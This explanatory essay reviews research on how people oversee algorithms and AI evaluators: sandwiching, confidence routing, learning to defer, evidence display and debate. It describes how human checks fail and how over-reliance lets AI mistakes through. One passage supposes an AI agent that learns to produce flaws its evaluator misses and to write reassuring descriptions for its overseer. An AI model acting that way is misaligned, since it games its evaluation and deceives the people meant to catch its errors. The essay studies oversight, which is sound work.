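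The teams' notes give some idea of how the score helped. With the score available, teams more often mentioned siblings or custody (up 4.1 percentage points, p = 0.059) and used words about time, such as "new" and "prior" (up 4.3 points, p = 0.039). Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Workers could already look up almost everything the model used, so Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved them the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them focus on the new allegation. If so, the gain depended on the workers' private information, which the score helped them use better. The researchers can't rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number at all reminded teams to think about the family's past.

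The workers could look better informed than they were for two other reasons. First, the score predicts removal, but the teams had to decide whether a visit would help. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so a team could fully believe the score and still see no point in another visit. Second, the workers may have cared about fairness. In the simulation, the algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the score did.

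### Cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still know things that it doesn't, so comparing their accuracy won't reveal private information. Alur and colleagues devised a test that looks only at cases the algorithm can't tell apart:

1. Choose a class of algorithms that could realistically do the job, and decide what recorded information they would receive.
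2. Sort past cases into groups within which none of these algorithms can predict the outcome much better than by guessing the group's average.
3. Within each group, check whether the expert's judgments predict the outcome.

To make the second step exact, write X for the recorded information, Y for the outcome and f(X) for an algorithm's prediction. A group S is indistinguishable, up to a small tolerance α, if every algorithm f in the class satisfies

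|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when neither pattern holds. If the expert's judgments clearly covary with Y inside such a group, she adds something that no algorithm in the class could.

Suppose the evaluator gives 200 patches the same 5% probability of harm, and 10 of them turn out to be harmful. The score can't distinguish those 10 from the other 190. The engineer felt uneasy about 40 of the 200. If her unease were unrelated to harm, about 2 of those 40 would be harmful. If 6 are, 15% of the patches that worried her are harmful, compared with 2.5% of the others, and she passes the test.

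Alur and colleagues tried it on 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score based on nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, helps doctors decide whether to admit each patient. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% of all the patients went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return to hospital after going home. As predictions of those outcomes, the doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting only the patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time.

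This doesn't mean the doctors judged badly. The rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed to stay, while the doctors sent home only about 1%. They admitted many patients unnecessarily to avoid this more serious mistake.

Comparing patients with identical records was impractical because the 2,893 patients used to build the groups fell into 669 groups, most of them tiny. The researchers therefore chose a class of simple decision trees that reach a prediction after at most three questions, which produced seven larger groups. Among the other 724 patients, the doctors' decisions still helped predict which patients within a group would do badly, most clearly in one group.

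The practical gain was small. Using the doctors' decisions reduced the average squared error of the predictions from 0.144 to 0.136, which could easily be chance. Alur and colleagues also considered letting doctors decide only in the group where they added most, and applying a fixed rule to everyone else. This would cut admissions among patients who didn't need to stay from 77% to 54%, but it would admit only 97.4% of those who did need to, below the 99% that medical guidelines ask for. The researchers compared many such policies on the same 724 patients, so the ones that look best would probably do a little worse on new patients.

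The test doesn't show whether an expert who passes has better evidence or better judgment. A doctor might notice that a patient looks pale, which isn't among the nine facts, or she might combine the nine facts in a way too complicated for a three-question tree. Alur and colleagues say that either would count. A more capable AI could match her use of the nine facts, but it couldn't see the patient's face unless someone gave it a picture.

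The test also doesn't justify any particular override. In the patch example, the engineer's unease is evidence of harm, since it raises the probability from 5% to 15%. But the company blocks patches only when that probability is above 30%, so she would be wrong to block any of the 40 because of her unease alone. If she blocked them all, she would stop 34 harmless patches along with the 6 harmful ones. The test evaluates her judgments as a group, so it can't identify which 6 patches are harmful.

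### Advisers who know why a student is struggling

Private information is harder to detect when people act on it, because their actions can change the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Discretion in the Loop*, which studies a trial at Georgia State University. Of the 1,037 students who took part, 520 received a programme with automatic warnings about academic risk, regular reviews of their degree plans and specially trained advisers. Their grades averaged 0.16 points higher after four years, and their graduation rate was 7% higher after six.

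The trial can't show that the advisers' private knowledge produced these gains, because the students received all parts of the programme at once and their advisers had about 150 students each, half the university's usual number. Of the eleven institutions that tried the programme, only Georgia State saw significant benefits, and the trial's original evaluators attributed this partly to the other institutions' difficulty carrying it out.

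Schechtman and colleagues therefore examined the programme's records of 3,507 meetings with 424 students. After each meeting, the adviser had logged which of 20 kinds of help she gave. The researchers paired students whose enrolment data were nearly alike, then swapped the logged actions at random within pairs. If the enrolment data fully explained any connection between the advisers' actions and later results, swapping the actions should have made no systematic difference.

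It did make a difference for five kinds of help, which accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the records. On this basis, the researchers estimate that two out of three actions were "plausibly" targeted by experts using information the algorithm lacked. They count an action as expertly targeted only if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of private information, and it helps because of what that information revealed. They also prove that no amount of data on records, actions and outcomes can establish all three conditions without further assumptions.

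Their own results illustrate the difficulty. Students who were recommended a timetable were more likely to return the next term, but students who ask for a timetable probably already plan to return. Three of the five kinds of help, including telling a student to make an appointment, were associated with lower grades. The advisers' notes suggest they may have spotted students who were already in trouble, but we can't tell from the grades alone whether the advice did harm.

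The two-thirds figure is also based on a generous count, which includes every action of the five kinds, even those advisers took routinely. The researchers matched students only on enrolment data, so an adviser who reacted to last term's grades might seem to have private information even though a warning system could have used the same grades. When advisers noted why they had told a student to make an appointment, the reason was usually that the student had missed one or never booked, which a booking system could have recorded.

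Some of the notes describe private information that clearly mattered. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together. Another was at university mainly because of pressure from a father who had never been able to go, so the adviser looked for classes that might inspire the student. These notes are good evidence that advisers acted on relevant information the algorithm lacked, but it is unknown how much of the improvement in grades came from this.

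### Giving advice the same weight every time

Even people with valuable private information may use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) proposed that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm much the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks. They call this naïve advice-weighting. In Schechtman and colleagues' summary, people rely on the algorithm too much when their own insights are more valuable and too little when those insights are less valuable.

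This habit can look successful. Suppose an overseer has useful private information in half of her cases. In those cases, the average squared error is 1 for her predictions and 9 for the algorithm's. In the other half, the figures are reversed. If her errors and the algorithm's are independent, her options compare as follows.

| What she does | Error when she knows more | Error when she knows less | Average |
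|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses only the algorithm** | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| **Uses only her own prediction** | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| **Always gives both equal weight** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Uses whichever is better informed** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Chooses the best weight for each kind of case** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Equal weights halve the error, so an experiment would show that she and the algorithm do better together than either does alone. Yet in every case, she would have done better to listen only to whichever of them knew more. No constant weight can achieve that, and equal weights are the best constant weights here. The earlier calculation of how far to trust her own reading has the same limit, because a weight that is right for her information on average may be badly wrong in a broken-leg case.

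She can vary the weight only if she can tell when she knows more, and for that she has to know what the algorithm has already taken into account. According to Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which information the algorithm uses makes them less prone to constant weighting. The Colorado workers knew that the score summarised a family's history and left out the new allegation. They could look up most of that history themselves, so they might have counted it twice, an error that Amin and colleagues model as correlation neglect, but outcomes still improved. Grimon and Mills think the clear division of knowledge helped, although their trial didn't compare it with any other arrangement.

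Guo and Spiess would have the algorithm show people a few important facts about each case instead of a verdict, so that people could combine those facts with their own. They tested this with a simulated user predicting house prices, not with real people. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each house cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every house. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts, because the simulated user drew misleading conclusions from some of them.

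If the evaluator showed the engineer the three most important features of the patch without giving a verdict, she could easily add what she knows about the server. But she would then have to judge the whole patch herself, which the evaluator does better. Highlighting features this way suits an overseer who judges well but has little time.

### From risk scores to AI evaluators

The social workers and doctors could follow the score or depart from it, but they couldn't tell the algorithm about the new allegation or the patient's face and get a revised score. The engineer can usually tell the evaluator about the server and ask again. These field studies provide little evidence about how well that works, so they are most relevant when she can't share what she knows or when the evaluator doesn't respond sensibly to it.

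The algorithms in these studies also worked from a narrow set of facts, such as nine measurements or a family's past contact with an agency. A modern evaluator may read the whole program, its test results and months of discussion about it. The engineer will then have fewer real exceptions to find, but she may be just as inclined to see them. Suppose the formula at the start of this section were right 950 times out of 1,000 and only 5 of its mistakes involved a broken leg. Suppose she still overrode it in 60 other cases, and it was right in about 95% of those. She would correct fewer mistakes with her private knowledge than before and lose more correct verdicts to false alarms, so the score would fall from 950 to 901.

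Nobody in these studies was trying to fool the algorithm, either. The patients with bleeding, for example, were not trying to get low scores. But an AI agent trained on an evaluator's verdicts may produce work with exactly the flaws that the evaluator misses. Alur and colleagues assume that new cases resemble the old ones, which would then no longer be true. A person with information that the evaluator wasn't given could then be more useful than her record on ordinary cases suggests. But the agent may also have learned to write descriptions that reassure her, so she can't assume that her own judgment is still as good as it was.

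Another difference is that hospitals learn within weeks whether a patient came back, while an engineer usually doesn't find out whether a patch she blocked would have done any harm. People seem to work better with AI when they learn how their decisions turned out. Without that feedback, the engineer could block harmless patches for years and believe each time that she had prevented a disaster.

Finally, average accuracy is often a poor measure of what an overseer contributes, as it was for the emergency doctors. If a harmful patch costs the company as much as 100 needless delays, an engineer saves it money by overruling the evaluator to stop one harmful patch and 50 harmless ones. She costs it money if she stops 150 harmless ones along with the harmful one. Both times she lowers the share of correct verdicts, so an experiment that reported only that share would count her as a failure in both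 cases.

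## What happens when people check a model that usually knows better?

The Colorado social workers had heard allegations that their algorithm never received. Overseers often have no such extra information. An engineer may have to approve a patch in a programming language she hardly knows, or a rater may have to mark an answer about surgery. Either can question the AI and look things up, but may still do worse than if they had accepted its judgment.

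### Exam questions with a chatbot's help

Early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested people working with an early Anthropic chatbot. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check those answers against the experts' answers.

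One group answered multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Another answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left no time to read the story. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| **Model alone, best method** | 65.6 | 66.9 |
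| **People with the model** | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| **Experts (published estimates)** | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone on both tasks. They thought they had learned how to question it. On the exam questions, they asked for single facts before asking about the whole problem, asked whether each answer was true or false in a separate question, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would give the same answer.

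But each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out one from each because that person did better alone than the model did. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which overseers can't usually expect. The model also made people overconfident. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues didn't think their results justified using the method in high-stakes situations.

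### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

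This gives no sign that cross-examination produced the gain. It doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm either, since people probably ask it more when a question is hard. Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

A person can beat both her own score and the model's by copying the model only on questions she can't answer. Suppose she knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses on the other 60. She should get about 55 right. The model gets 65% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, she gets 40 + 39 = 79 right, without checking any of the answers she copied.

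Suppose the model improves to 95%. The same strategy gives 40 + 57 = 97, so she corrects two of its five mistakes. But a better model will probably get right most of the questions she can answer, and its remaining mistakes will tend to be on questions she can't. If all five are, she corrects none of them. This would provide little oversight, because she would approve any answer the model gave to a question she couldn't answer, even a deliberately wrong one.

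The strategy can't explain the results on the timed stories, where nobody knew the answers beforehand and the length of the conversation made no clear difference. Participants there often asked the model for a quotation and then found it in the text. This was real checking, and it worked because checking a quotation is much quicker than reading a story.

### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the AI alone was right about 75% of the time.

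In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after talking freely with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. Half first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%. The other half got 69% right, significantly worse than the model. The participants had started at 55%, so the model helped them, but they would have done at least as well by copying its answers.

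In the second experiment, people had more time, more pay and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave a new probability. Then they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, before giving a final probability. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

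The list didn't help. People who had it got 73% right, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse. This was partly because the list often pointed people towards wrong answers. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

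Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed" it, and said they could have put the probability at 100%.

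Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence that it is right, but how much depends on how likely the search was to catch a mistake. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time. If it is wrong, 20 minutes of research has a 20% chance of turning up something that contradicts it. If it is right, the same research has a 5% chance of turning up something that only seems to contradict it. A researcher who finds no apparent contradiction should raise her confidence in the answer from 75% to 78%, while one who finds one should lower hers to 43%. When the AI is wrong, four in five researchers will find nothing, but the average confidence across all of them should still fall to about 71%.

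Even after a poor search, people who weigh such evidence correctly should likewise become less confident, on average, in wrong answers. The participants became more confident, which suggests that they gave too much weight to evidence that agreed with the AI. But the experiment had only 12 wrong answers, and those questions may instead have had unusually misleading sources.

Recchia and colleagues say we can conclude little about scalable oversight in general from their results. They tested two simple kinds of help on two-choice questions, with judges who weren't experts. They didn't test debates with several rounds. People might also be less biased when answers are easier to check.

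### Sending people the doubtful cases

Under confidence routing, the AI's verdict stands when its confidence is above some threshold, and a person decides the other cases. Jain and colleagues tried this in the DeepMind fact-checking study. Across all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

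That is about 30 more correct ratings out of 1,918. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sentences.

Later studies found it hard to repeat this success on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On the 952 questions they kept for testing routing, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right and majority votes of ordinary people got 49.9%. The best routing rule got 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

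People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect router would have scored about 78%. The routers fell far short of this because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. Yet on two of the three deception tasks, people and the AI made unusually different mistakes. On one of those two, people were good at spotting manipulation attempts, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats.

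The largest study so far, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), used 3,957 items from eight datasets. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and AI often make mistakes, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Votes by three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. A perfect rule for choosing between the human and AI answers on each item would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below what the better of the two, human or AI, scored alone.

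But the same study gives a good reason to keep people involved. People's mistakes correlated less with an AI's (0.41) than Sonnet's did with those of Google's Gemini (0.60), so a perfect router would have gained more from pairing either model with people than from pairing the two models. Nobody has such a router, but a company that replaces its human reviewers with a second AI may lose the more independent check.

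### Who would do better on this case?

Confidence routing looks only at how likely the AI is to be wrong. A person may be even more likely to be wrong about the same case. Learning to defer is a way of training a router to take both into account. The router learns from past cases, ideally ones that both parties have judged, and sends each new case to whichever has the lower expected loss, meaning the average cost of their mistakes on cases like it. If x is everything the router sees and c is the cost of the overseer's time, it sends her the case when

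E(loss if she decides | x) + c < E(loss if the evaluator decides | x).

The table shows three invented kinds of patch. The confidence router sends the overseer any patch on which the evaluator has more than a 20% chance of error. For simplicity, all errors are equally bad and the overseer's time isn't counted.

| Subject of the patch | Evaluator's errors | Overseer's errors | Confidence routing | Lower expected loss |
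|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encryption** | 30% | 45% | Overseer | Evaluator |
| **Routine repairs** | 3% | 8% | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| **The company's billing rules** | 15% | 5% | Evaluator | Overseer |

Confidence routing sends her the encryption patches, which she judges less accurately than the evaluator does, and keeps the billing patches from her. The comparison could change again if some errors did more harm than others, because she might make more mistakes than the evaluator but avoid the most harmful ones.

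Training such a router requires a record of how well each party performs, which is hard to get where nobody can establish the right answer. The record also goes out of date. In a later round of the DeepMind study, practice had raised individual raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%, so a router trained on their early work would have sent them too few cases.

Training hasn't reliably helped so far either. Shi and colleagues tested some routers that predicted each party's chance of being right from how confident both were, but these didn't consistently do better than choosing the more confident party.

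### What a router cannot see

A more serious problem arises when the overseer knows something the evaluator doesn't. A router that gets only the information the evaluator gets must treat two patches the same way if they look the same to the evaluator, even if the overseer knows that one will run on an exposed server.

In the earlier example, the evaluator assigns each of the 1,000 patches a 5% chance of doing harm, although 20 of the 115 that will run on exposed servers are harmful. A confidence router would probably leave all 1,000 to the evaluator, because 95% confidence looks safe enough.

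Learning to defer doesn't solve this. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for installing a safe patch, −9 for a harmful one and 0 for blocking, the evaluator would install all 1,000 patches. If the overseer blocked the 115, the company would lose 95 from the safe patches among them but save 180 from the harmful ones, a gain of 85. The router can't identify those 115 in advance, so it has to send her all 1,000 or none. Sending her all of them would gain an average of only 0.085 per patch. If each review costs 0.2, a perfectly trained router will correctly send her none, because the reviews would cost more than they gain.

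If she could call in the 115 patches herself, the reviews would cost 23 and the company would still be 62 better off. She needs a way to request cases that the router wouldn't send, and a simple one is to let her mark a project "show me these". She wouldn't have to give a reason, so she could use what she knows about the server without disclosing it. If that fact weren't confidential, she could tell the evaluator instead. She would have to use the mark sparingly, since people tend to see too many exceptions.

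A router can use the overseer's confidence as a clue to what she knows, as some routers did in the studies by Xu, Shi and their colleagues. But it gets her confidence only after she has looked at the case, so it saves none of her time. Her confidence may also be a weak guide.

A router can miss mistakes even without private information. In the DeepMind study, the AI rated about 236 sentences wrongly and was confident about about 125 of them, so over half of its mistakes never reached a person under the routing rule. Shi and colleagues suggest testing new kinds of assistance on confidently wrong answers in particular, because confidence routing may keep these from human review.

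### Showing a verdict or showing the evidence

The help people receive can also make them less useful as a check. Jain and colleagues showed each group of raters a different part of the AI fact-checker's output, then compared them with unassisted raters on the 280 doubtful sentences.

Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its confidence or its reasoning and evidence. In both cases, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Seeing the verdict alone had no clear effect of this kind. The researchers had warned raters in several places that the AI could be mistaken, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent over-reliance.

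Showing raters only the AI's search results and selected quotations worked best. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no detectable harm. For the 280 sentences, the researchers then used majority votes from raters who had this evidence, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because these raters could have taken part in the earlier rounds.

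Once raters had more experience, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

If the company employs people to catch the AI's mistakes, it should judge the help it gives them by how many mistakes they catch. Average accuracy can favor showing people the AI's verdict even if they then catch none. When the AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those who saw only the evidence. If these figures held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, raters who saw only the evidence would average about 78.5%. Those who also saw the reasoning and verdict would average at least 81.7%, even if they were fooled by every mistake. Both averages are below the 95% the company could get by using the AI alone.

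Shi and colleagues show how misleading the average can be. They tried two kinds of help. One showed people up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other split the task into parts and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. The second row of the table is the relevant one for catching mistakes.

| People's accuracy | Three possible answers (Sonnet) | Task in parts (Gemini) |
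|---|---|---|
| **All items** | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| **Items the model got wrong** | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| **Items the model got right** | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind of help and 84.9% with the second. These comparisons are observational, so the help may not explain the whole drop. Still, Xu and colleagues found something similar when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

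Splitting a task into parts can hide what the overseer is supposed to judge. In Xu and colleagues' version, the task was to say whether the AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the AI that split up the task sometimes turned a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening. People could answer all of those questions well without considering whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

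Evidence is especially useful to an overseer with private information. If the evaluator gives the engineer only its estimate that the patch has a 5% chance of doing harm, she can't tell what assumptions about the server it used. If it also shows her the line in the documentation that lists the program as accessible only to staff, she will see at once that the documentation is out of date. She can then give the evaluator the missing fact instead of estimating the danger herself.

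But the AI chooses which evidence to show, and a selection of true quotations can mislead the overseer as badly as a wrong verdict. Having her write down her own view before she sees anything from the AI might guard against this. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this idea. A participant in Bowman and colleagues' study noticed that asking for facts first made it easier to resist false answers.

### Arguments for both sides

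In a debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which answer is right. The hope is that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, so the judge can find it without being an expert. Seeing both sides might also protect her from confirmation bias.

Some evidence supports the second benefit. In *Confirmation bias*, a longer version of the paper on the two experiments, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that people who read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate than the others on questions the model had got wrong. However, the researchers hadn't planned the accuracy comparison on those questions in advance, and overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

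The DeepMind study also included a simple debate, in which raters saw two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite ratings. These raters showed no sign of over-reliance, but they were no more accurate than unassisted raters and less accurate than those who saw only the evidence. The debate had twice as much text as any other kind of help, so raters may have ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained their model to argue for both sides.

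Other experiments have found that debate beats advice from a single AI that argues for the wrong answer half the time. That is a weak baseline, because an AI that usually knows better will usually argue for the right answer. In 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with a leading model that gave and defended its own answer. In a 2024 study they describe, by Kenton and colleagues, weaker language models acted as the judges, and debate had no consistent advantage over a single model that chose which answer to argue for. The judges did better with debate when that model chose the wrong answer, and worse when it chose the right one.

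Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier work that debate helps only when the debaters and the judge have different knowledge, for example when only the debaters can read the text they are arguing about. The engineer's case is the reverse, because she knows about the exposed server and the debaters don't. Two copies of the evaluator could argue at length about whether the patch is safe without either mentioning the server. She would have to tell them about it and ask each side to respond, which would take more than one round of debate.
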